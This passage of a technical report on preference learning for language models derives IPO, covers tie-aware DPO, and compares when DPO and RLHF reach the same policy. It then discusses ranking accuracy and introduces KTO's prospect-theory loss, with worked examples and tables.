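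The toy problems probably exaggerate the danger for language models. They give each response its own parameter and train for thousands of steps. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit each other's effect, and developers can stop training early. But early stopping makes the final policy depend on the learning rate and the number of steps, even though $\beta$ was meant to control it.

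### Deriving IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a general objective called ΨPO (the first letter is the Greek psi). For a single prompt, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y')\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

Here $p^*(y\succ y')$ is the true probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function. The IPO paper uses $\tau$ for the coefficient that this report calls $\beta$.

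If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log(q/(1-q))$, and Bradley-Terry holds, the log-odds equal the difference in rewards, so the objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. The log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to them, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. The second change therefore increases the objective over five times as much, although it affects fewer than one person in a hundred.

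IPO sets $\Psi(q) = q$, so the policy maximises the preference probability itself, minus the KL penalty. The derivation of DPO's optimal policy works here too:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{p^*(y\succ\mu)}{\beta}\right)$$

The reward is now $p^*(y\succ\mu)$, the average probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. It lies between 0 and 1, so the policy cannot change the odds between two responses by a factor of more than $e^{1/\beta}$.

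To turn this into a loss on pairs, let $h_\pi(y,y')$ be the log-ratio of policy to reference model for $y$ minus the same log-ratio for $y'$. This is DPO's margin divided by $\beta$. For the optimal policy,

$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \frac{p^*(y\succ\mu) - p^*(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}$$

The average win probabilities on the right are unknown. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a squared-error loss can use individual labels in their place, 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost, without changing the best policy. Each labelled pair then counts twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the target for $h_\pi$ is $1/\beta$, and with the loser first it is 0. The two squared errors are jointly smallest halfway between, which gives the IPO loss:

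$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but IPO's loss rises again once the gap passes $1/(2\beta)$, so training narrows it. The table shows the result for two responses that each start with a probability of 0.5, when everyone prefers the same one.

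| $\beta$ | IPO's target for the log-ratio gap | Final probability of the preferred response, IPO | Final probability, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 1 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO still makes the preferred response almost certain in this tiny example. But whole responses can have very large log-ratios. At the same $\beta$, a DPO margin of 2 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 20, four times IPO's target.

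In the example with 1,000 equal responses, IPO stayed close to the uniform policy when $\beta$ was high. At low $\beta$ it failed as DPO did, because there were too few comparisons. With 100 responses, both methods approached the right answer as data accumulated, and IPO needed a fraction of the comparisons that DPO did. These results support the mathematics, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

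### The limits of IPO

IPO gives every labelled pair the same target margin, however strong the preference. In DPO's terms, this margin is ½, which corresponds to a 62% preference under Bradley-Terry. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that this exaggerates weak preferences and suppresses strong ones. With only one label per pair, IPO trains towards the same gap whether the preferred response is barely better or better in almost everyone's view.

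Repeated labels reduce this problem. If 80 of 100 people prefer a response, 80 labels pull the gap towards $1/(2\beta)$ and 20 pull it towards $-1/(2\beta)$, so the gap settles at $0.3/\beta$, which is 60% of the full target. With one label per pair, IPO can recover the strength of a preference only by generalising across similar pairs.

Rho's remedy is to train a reward model first, use it to estimate how strong each preference is, and weight DPO's loss accordingly. On TL;DR summaries with a 7-billion-parameter model, this beat the strongest alternative, a version of DPO that adjusts $\beta$ for each batch, by about 5 percentage points at ordinary sampling temperatures. But the method requires a reward model, which DPO was designed to remove.

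Another weakness concerns the KL penalty. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, note that the DPO and IPO losses depend only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. If both responses become a thousand times less likely, neither loss changes. The proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the data cover every response the reference model can produce, so it does not rule this out in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves give an example with three responses, one absent from the data, in which infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

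IPO still reduces each response to one number, its average win probability. In the three-annotator cycle, with all responses equally common in the data, each response averages ½, and IPO leaves the policy at the reference model, as DPO does. Whenever all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win probability, so the two methods agree on which response is best and differ in how far they push the policy towards it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report an example with four responses where DPO and IPO favoured different ones. That disagreement is hard to reconcile with the probabilities they list, which give IPO's choice the highest average, unless the pairs were sampled unevenly.

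Uneven data can skew IPO's results too. If 60% of the responses in the cycle are copies of B, and A and C make up 20% each, A gets the highest average because it usually beats B. IPO then moves the policy towards A, even though two people in three prefer C to A.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, avoid this by drawing both responses from the current policy throughout training. As A becomes more common, C wins more often, so C's probability rises. They prove that the policy minimising this online loss is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player tries to produce the preferred response, subject to a KL penalty. At this equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching to another policy. In the cycle with a uniform reference model, the equilibrium gives the three responses equal probability.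 The method needs a separate preference model to label the new pairs, but this model only compares two responses at a time and doesn't have to score them individually.

### Adding ties to DPO

Developers commonly discard ties. Meta's Llama 3 team, for example, dropped pairs whose responses were similar in quality before DPO training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces Bradley-Terry with two models from the 1960s and 1970s that include a tie as a third outcome.

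The Rao-Kupper model assumes that people cannot perceive differences below a threshold $\alpha$. If $d$ is the margin between two responses, then

$$P(y_1\succ y_2) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d-\alpha) - \sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$, so that two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 2, the better response wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. If it is set to give the same probabilities for equally good responses, the better response wins 53% of the time at a margin of 2, ties 39% and loses 7%. Either model can replace the logistic function in DPO's loss. Training then still raises the margin for pairs with a clear winner, but moves it towards zero for tied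 pairs.

They tested this on translation with a 7-billion-parameter model and on TL;DR summaries with Pythia 2.8B. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding the ties to the training data for ordinary DPO, with the slightly better version labelled as the winner, reduced quality at nearly every level of KL divergence. With either of the new losses, adding the same ties did not cause this drop.

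In all cases the ties kept the policy closer to the reference model. This is expected mathematically, since the ideal margin for an evenly split pair is zero and the policy should keep the reference model's odds. However, these ties came from an automatic metric and, for the summaries, from the margins of an earlier DPO run, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when people declare a tie.

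### Learning when the preference model is wrong

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy. He assumes only that preferences depend on the policy through a single number for each comparison. The link, which converts this number into a probability, can be any function and need not be logistic. He proves that policies learned in this way converge towards the optimal one without knowledge of the link.

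Liu and colleagues describe DRPO, which combines a preference model with an estimate of the reference policy. Its estimates become accurate with enough data if either of these is correct, so the preference model can be wrong as long as the estimate of the reference policy is right.

Even a correct preference model does not guarantee a good result if the policy cannot represent the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with three responses in which DPO can learn a misaligned reward, even with unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly and perfect optimisation of the loss. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses how a wrong preference model affects DPO, a question it describes as less studied than the design of alternatives to DPO.

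## When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from RLHF's own objective, so in theory both methods have the same best policy. The theory relies on five conditions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The reward model can express the true reward, and the policy can express the best distribution over responses.
- There are enough labelled pairs.
- The pairs cover every response that the policy might produce.
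- Training finds the exact optimum.

Real language models don't fully meet any of these conditions. Of the five, the preference model matters least for the comparison. Even if people's choices don't follow Bradley-Terry, the result by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues means that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy whenever a finite best fit exists, though that policy may be wrong. If any of the other four conditions fails, the two methods can reach different policies.

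### Networks that are too limited

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO and RLHF by the true average reward of the final policy minus its KL penalty. They first assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so only the limits of the networks matter.

For example, suppose three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and −3, the reference model makes them equally likely, and $\beta = 1$. Suppose also that a network is too limited to tell B from C. A reward model built on this network must give B and C the same score, and a policy built on it must give them the same probability.

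| Which network is limited | RLHF's policy (A, B, C) | DPO's policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.27, 0.72, 0.01 | 0.27, 0.72, 0.01 |
| Only the policy | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.44, 0.28, 0.28 |
| Only the reward model | 0.44, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.27, 0.72, 0.01 |
| Both | 0.44, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.44, 0.28, 0.28 |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF does better, with a net score of −0.55 against DPO's −0.58. People prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to A only 5% of the time. DPO has to fit both figures with a single margin, so it fits their average, 39%, which puts B and C 0.45 below A. RLHF uses the average reward of B and C, −1, and moves further towards A. The difference comes from the logistic function. Once C loses nearly every comparison, lowering its reward further hardly changes the labels but still lowers the average reward.

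When only the reward model is limited, the same averaging happens inside the reward model. RLHF then optimises a reward that doesn't distinguish B from C, whereas DPO has no separate reward model and finds the best policy.

Shi and colleagues prove that the pattern in the middle two rows is general. With an adequate reward model and a limited policy, RLHF finds the best policy the network can express, and DPO does no better. With a limited reward model and an adequate policy, DPO is optimal and RLHF does no better. If both models are limited but can express exactly the same rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, the two methods perform equally well. If one model can express more than the other, either method can perform better, and extra capacity in the policy does not guarantee that DPO will.

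Online DPO, which labels fresh pairs during training, does not always help. Shi and colleagues construct a case with a limited policy where it does no better than ordinary DPO. But when the policy and reward model are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO, because it fits the implicit reward to the responses the current policy produces.

It is hard to say which row of the table describes real training. InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy, which suggests that the reward model was the weaker network. But the policy also has the harder task. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it needs a value for each token that takes the possible continuations into account. For every token except the last, this value is

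$$q^*(y_t) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{q^*(y_{t+1})/\beta}\Big]$$

and for the last token it is the reward of the whole response. The value of an early token therefore depends on what the reference model tends to write next as well as on the reward. Shi and colleagues conclude that a network of a given size is more likely to be adequate as a reward model than as a policy, which would favour RLHF.

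The experiments used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), with an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. Freezing the first half of the policy's layers limited the policy, and training only the reward model's last block and output layer limited the reward model. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited and lost to it when only the reward model was limited. RLHF also did worse when both were limited, probably because the reward model was more restricted than the policy. These results agree with the theory, but freezing layers is an artificial way to limit a network, and the experiments don't show how limited modern models are.

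### Too few labels

If the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, DPO and RLHF fit the same reward to the same preference pairs, however few there are. When pairs are scarce, the methods can give different results if the true reward has a simple structure that only the reward model can exploit.

Shi and colleagues construct such a case with responses of two tokens. The first token has $d$ features, and only $k$ of them directly affect the reward. A reward model can look for a solution that uses few features. The policy cannot, because its choice of first token must also allow for the likely second token, and that can depend on all $d$ features. With $n$ labelled pairs, the squared error in reward differences is of the order

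$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{for the reward model}, \qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{for DPO}$$

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, DPO needs roughly 14 times as many pairs for the same error, if the constants are similar.

The proof covers less than this figure suggests. The reward model gets the lower error only with an estimator that limits the number of features directly, which is hard to compute. For a more practical estimator, the guaranteed error is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO's error can't be lower than $d/n$ holds only when $n$ is around $d^2$ or more, and with that many pairs the practical estimator's guarantee is no better than DPO's. Engineers don't usually train reward models with either estimator.

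In experiments closer to normal practice, Shi and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy from the same SFT checkpoint on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward. This is direct evidence that the reward model has an advantage on small datasets, but it comes from one small model and doesn't show that the reward's simple structure is the cause.

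### Responses missing from the data

Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.45, B 0.45 and C 0.1, and the data compare only A with B. People prefer A 73% of the time, and $\beta = 1$. DPO's loss depends only on the odds between A and B, so it is the same however much probability goes to C.

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference model |
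|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.582 | 0.10 |
| 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.582 | 0.57 |
| 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.582 | 1.77 |

All three policies minimise the loss, but RLHF distinguishes between them because it samples from the policy during training. A policy that answers C 90% of the time incurs a penalty of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ each time it does so, and training preserves this behaviour only if the reward model scores C high enough to offset the penalty. If the reward model scores A, B and C at 0.5, −0.5 and 0, the best policy answers C 9% of the time. If it wrongly scores C at 4, the best policy answers C 84% of the time. RLHF therefore depends on how accurately the reward model scores a response that nobody compared, but the penalty still limits the effect of a scoring error.

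Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy RLHF can reach by fitting a reward model and optimising it exactly also minimises the DPO loss, including policies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. But RLHF can't reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss. In their counterexample, the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C none, and the only label says that A beats B. The DPO loss is lowest whenever B has a probability of zero, so a policy with 0.1 on A and 0.9 on C has the same loss as one that always answers A. RLHF can't produce the first policy, because the KL penalty for using C would be infinite.

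This shows what the DPO loss allows, not what training produces. If every response had its own parameter, training from the reference model in the earlier example would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. C would end up at 9%, just as in RLHF with a sensible reward model. In a neural network, updates for A and B also affect C. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts and eight possible responses, with data covering only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. PPO also did better than DPO in their language model experiments.

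Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the three-response counterexample assumes one response is preferred with certainty, which implies an infinite reward gap, and lets DPO's implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong. They prove that DPO can fail even when rewards are finite and the implicit reward is nearly right on the covered responses. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both A and B, and $\beta = 0.1$. Each then has $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its ideal probability. The remaining 63% can all go to C. If the reference model gives C a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite.

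Their positive results depend on how much more likely a policy can make a response than the reference model does. DPO has a guarantee if this ratio is at most some constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. RLHF needs only local coverage, a bound $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the reward on responses from the reference model, the shortfalls from the best net score are at most of the order

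$$C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{for DPO}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{for RLHF}$$

The local constant is never larger than the global one. A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the global constant is finite, but it is enormous. If the reference model gives the tokens of some 100-token response an average probability of 1%, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{200}$.

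RLHF's guarantee isn't strong either. It requires the learned reward to be bounded, since an infinite score for C would ruin RLHF in the same way. This is reasonable because engineers commonly clip or normalise rewards. If the rewards lie between −5 and 5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem limits the KL divergence to 100, which still allows very large changes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ can grow exponentially with this limit, but they assume $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is reasonably small.

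The experiments with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) are more informative about practice, because they change only one part of DPO. HyPO keeps DPO's loss on the offline pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy, which need no labels. On TL;DR summaries with Pythia 2.8B, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Pythia 1.4B, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, but scores varied by about 2.5 points between random seeds. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 30.7%. So the missing penalty on the policy's own responses accounts for part of DPO's weakness, but probably not all of it, because HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summaries.

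### Training that stops short of the optimum

Even with the same optimum, two methods can produce different policies if training doesn't reach it. In the original film-review experiment, DPO beat PPO even when PPO used the true scores, so poor optimisation is a likelier cause than the weak reward model that Shi and colleagues blame. DPO also fails to reach its optimum when the labels for a pair are unanimous, because the optimal margin is then infinite.

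The choice of training pairs also affects how training approaches the optimum. Shi and colleagues study a sampler for online DPO that mixes two kinds of pair. Some pairs contain two responses from the current policy. Others contain one response from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model and one from a version pulled back towards it. With this mixture, online DPO's gradient approximates that of the RLHF objective, but the approximation can become poor when rewards are large or the implicit reward fits badly. In their experiments with GPT-2-large, RLHF gained a clear advantage as they increased the reward scale from 0.4 to 4.

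### A reference model that favours the dispreferred response

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes a further condition. The best RLHF policy for a reward $r$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model favours $y_l$ strongly enough, the first term on the right outweighs the second, and the best policy still favours $y_l$. According to the paper, DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if this never happens in the training data.

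The claim fails on a simple example. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.01 and B 0.99, and $\beta = 0.1$. The reward gap is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. RLHF multiplies the odds of A by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, which raises its probability to 0.37. With 60 labels for A and 40 for B, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, which gives the same policy. Both policies still give B, the minority's choice, the higher probability because the KL penalty for a larger change would outweigh the extra reward. If B's reward is set to 0, always answering A would give a reward of 0.41 and a penalty of 0.46.

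The paper's appendix acknowledges that the algebra behind DPO works whichever response the optimum favours. It argues that the objectives still differ, because DPO's loss always falls as the preferred response's margin grows, which puts the optimum at an infinite margin. The optimal margin is infinite only if all the labels for the pair agree. With a 60–40 split, the opposing labels limit it to 0.41.

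The formal proof has the same weakness. The proof that the condition is necessary starts from RLHF's best policy, slightly raises the odds of the preferred response, and finds that DPO's loss falls. This step assumes that every label favours the same response, and it would work equally well if the reference model ranked the pair correctly. The proof that the condition is sufficient assumes instead that labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities. If labels follow those probabilities throughout, the equivalence holds whether or not the condition is met. DPO misses RLHF's optimum for the true reward, even when the condition is met, if every label favours the same response throughout.

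What remains is a real limitation of the objective that the two methods share. Theorem 4.3 in *KTO* gives the same inequality for a prompt with contradictory labels. If a proportion $p > 0.5$ of the labels favour $y_a$ over $y_b$, DPO's optimal policy favours $y_b$ whenever

$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_a\mid x) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)$$

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the corresponding formula for both DPO and RLHF. The table shows how many times more likely the minority's preferred response must be than the majority's under the reference model for the optimal policy to keep favouring the minority's.

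| Share of people who prefer the other response | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 59,000 | 9 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 81 |

These ratios apply to whole responses, so even a large ratio can mean a small difference per token. For two responses of 100 tokens, a factor of 58 is an average difference of about 4% per token. A difference in length can matter even more, since every extra token lowers a response's total probability. Ten extra tokens with an average probability of one half lower it by a factor of about 1,000.

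*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports that the RLHF optimum would favour the dispreferred response in 45.5% of a set of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 47 across pairs, while the average correction from the reward was only 0.20. That correction implies an average reward gap of 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry means the better response is preferred 50.5% of the time, so the rewards were probably not on the right scale. If people preferred the better response 75% of the time, the correction would be 11 and, assuming normally distributed log-odds, the optimum would still favour the dispreferred response in about 37% of pairs.

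The paper also blames DPO's training, arguing that the gradient is too weak to correct badly misranked pairs. In fact, every pair starts with the same gradient weight, however badly the reference model ranks it. But reversing a pair that starts with log-odds of −47 requires a margin of 4.7, and by then the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.009. If the labels are noisy, the weight should shrink like this, because a margin of 4.7 already represents 99% agreement. If everyone agrees, the optimum would reverse the ranking, but training may stop too early to reach it.

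To test the effect of a bad reference model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on dispreferred responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and used the rest for preference training. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own method, constrained preference optimisation, scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. It changes DPO to require a larger margin between the preferred and dispreferred responses, especially when the reference model gives both a low probability. These results suggest an extra margin helps after bad fine-tuning, but the researchers didn't run RLHF, so they don't show that it would have done better than DPO.

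Another of their tests counts against the proposed explanation. They replaced the reference model's log-odds with zero wherever that model favoured the dispreferred response, so DPO no longer started from a negative target. This version won 23.9% of length-controlled comparisons, against 34.0% for constrained preference optimisation, so most of that gap must have another cause.

### How often trained models rank pairs correctly

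Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured it on public models from 2023 and early 2024 and found that most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. They also used their formula to calculate the accuracy of an ideal policy, trained perfectly from the same reference model on the true proportions of human preferences. The table gives the results on AlpacaFarm validation data, with the median ideal accuracy over a range of $\beta$.

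| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal accuracy | Ranking accuracy per token | Ideal accuracy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The scores in the first column are lower partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, which reduces their total probability. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length removes much of this effect and brings the models slightly above chance. Chen, Malladi and colleagues caution that these per-token scores may mean little in practice because it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised probabilities.

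The large gap to the ideal reflects more than bad optimisation. The ideal policy has trained perfectly on the test pairs, whereas the public models had to generalise to them. The ideal accuracy also depends on the estimated strength of the preferences. A unanimous vote implies an infinite reward gap, so the ideal policy always ranks that pair correctly, even if only a few people voted. The 2026 measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with their tiny reward gaps, imply an ideal accuracy of only 54.5%. The two estimates come from different data and models, but they differ enough to show that nobody yet has a reliable ceiling for this measure.

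A model can also have a low DPO loss and low ranking accuracy. The loss falls when the preferred response's odds over the rejected one rise relative to the reference model, even if the preferred response remains less likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking of two responses and that the reference model's probabilities largely determined the final accuracy. Fine-tuning on preferred responses beforehand did not help much, because it does not show the model which responses are worse.

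"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Ranking accuracy rose with the win rate early in training, but they moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference model. The policy can write better responses while ranking other models' responses badly, and users only see the responses it writes.

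## KTO: learning from single good or bad responses

DPO and IPO learn from pairs of responses, but most feedback doesn't come in pairs. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down judges only one response. *KTO*, by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, introduced a method that learns from such single judgements. Each training example is a prompt, a response and a label of "desirable" or "undesirable". KTO keeps DPO's reference model.

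DPO's implicit reward differs from the true reward by an unknown constant for each prompt, which cancels only when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. KTO learns from single responses, so it has no second reward to subtract. It instead compares each response with a reference point, an idea from behavioural economics.

### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and extended it in 1992. It describes how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome $z$, such as a sum of money, by its distance $d = z - z_0$ from a reference point $z_0$. A positive distance is a gain and a negative one a loss. The theory's value function converts this distance into the value that a person attaches to the outcome:

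$$v = \begin{cases} d^{\,\alpha} & \text{for a gain} \\ -\lambda\,|d|^{\alpha} & \text{for a loss} \end{cases}$$

An $\alpha$ below 1 means diminishing sensitivity, so a second $100 adds less value than the first. A $\lambda$ above 1 means loss aversion. The median values in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$, which give a gain of $100 a value of 58 and a loss of $100 a value of −129.

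*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. It pays $60 on average, but most people would give it up for far less. With the median values, the function above estimates that amount at about $30.

The full theory also has a weighting function, because people overestimate the chance of rare outcomes. KTO leaves this out on the grounds that people never see a language model's full distribution over responses.

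### The loss

In KTO, the outcome is the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Let $u$ be its distance from the reference point:

$$u = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - z_0$$

The loss for one example is then

$$\ell_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta u)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big(1-\sigma(-\beta u)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

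Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, both weights are 1, the log-ratio is 25 and the reference point is 5. Then $u = 20$ and $\sigma(\beta u) = \sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so the loss is about 0.12 for a desirable response and 0.88 for an undesirable one.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The logistic function still gives diminishing sensitivity. At $\beta = 0.1$, raising $u$ from 0 to 10 increases $\sigma(\beta u)$ from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 30 to 40 adds only 0.03. A higher $\beta$ makes the function flatten sooner. In practice $\beta$ has a similar effect to the $\beta$ in DPO, although KTO's $\beta$ does not come from a KL penalty.

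KTO replaces prospect theory's loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ with two weights, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. Prospect theory applies $\lambda$ to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO applies its weights by label, so a desirable response has the same weight on either side of $z_0$. Both weights are 1 by default and the logistic function is symmetric, so default KTO has no loss aversion.

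The weights are mainly useful for unbalanced data. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, setting $\lambda_U = 1$ puts $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. This range generally gives gains more total weight than losses, the opposite of loss aversion. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest that giving losses more weight may work better.

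### Estimating the reference point

KTO defines $z_0$ as the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. A response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds this average. If training makes a desirable response more likely through a crude change that affects all responses, $z_0$ rises as well and the loss hardly falls.

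Subtracting the exact KL divergence for each prompt would also remove the unknown constant. In the three-response example used earlier to derive DPO, the optimal policy had log-ratios of −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973 and a KL divergence of 0.32. Subtracting the divergence from each log-ratio gives −1.35, −0.35 and 0.65. These are the true rewards (0, 1 and 2) minus their average under the policy, 1.35.

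But calculating the divergence means sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it from a microbatch, the handful of $m$ examples that a GPU processes together. It matches each prompt with the next example's response, so that $x_1$ goes with $y_2$, $x_2$ with $y_3$, and $x_m$ with $y_1$. The estimate is the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative:

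$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

Using the correctly matched responses would take less computation, since their log-probabilities are already available. However, these responses are often in the dataset because they are clear examples of good or bad answers, so their log-ratios tend to be extreme.

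The estimate is biased because the responses come from the dataset instead of the policy and were written for other prompts. Replacing negative averages with zero pushes the estimate up, but it can also be too low, because the policy may learn to make undesirable responses unlikely after any prompt. And since all the examples in a microbatch share one estimate, the constant for each prompt no longer cancels exactly. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that people's reference points are also biased, towards whatever they have recently judged. The analogy is loose, and the paper does not test whether the two biases are alike.

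To keep training stable, Ethayarajh and colleagues treat $\hat z_0$ as a constant and pass no gradient through it. Otherwise, the policy could reduce the loss on desirable examples by making the mismatched pairs less likely, which has nothing to do with the quality of the answers. In DPO, the dispreferred response serves as the reference point for the preferred one, and the gradient does make it less likely.

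If SFT on the desirable responses comes before KTO, the estimate soon approaches zero. In that case, the KTO paper suggests setting it to zero and skipping the extra computation.

### Which examples KTO learns from

The gradient for one example is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta u)\big(1-\sigma(\beta u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

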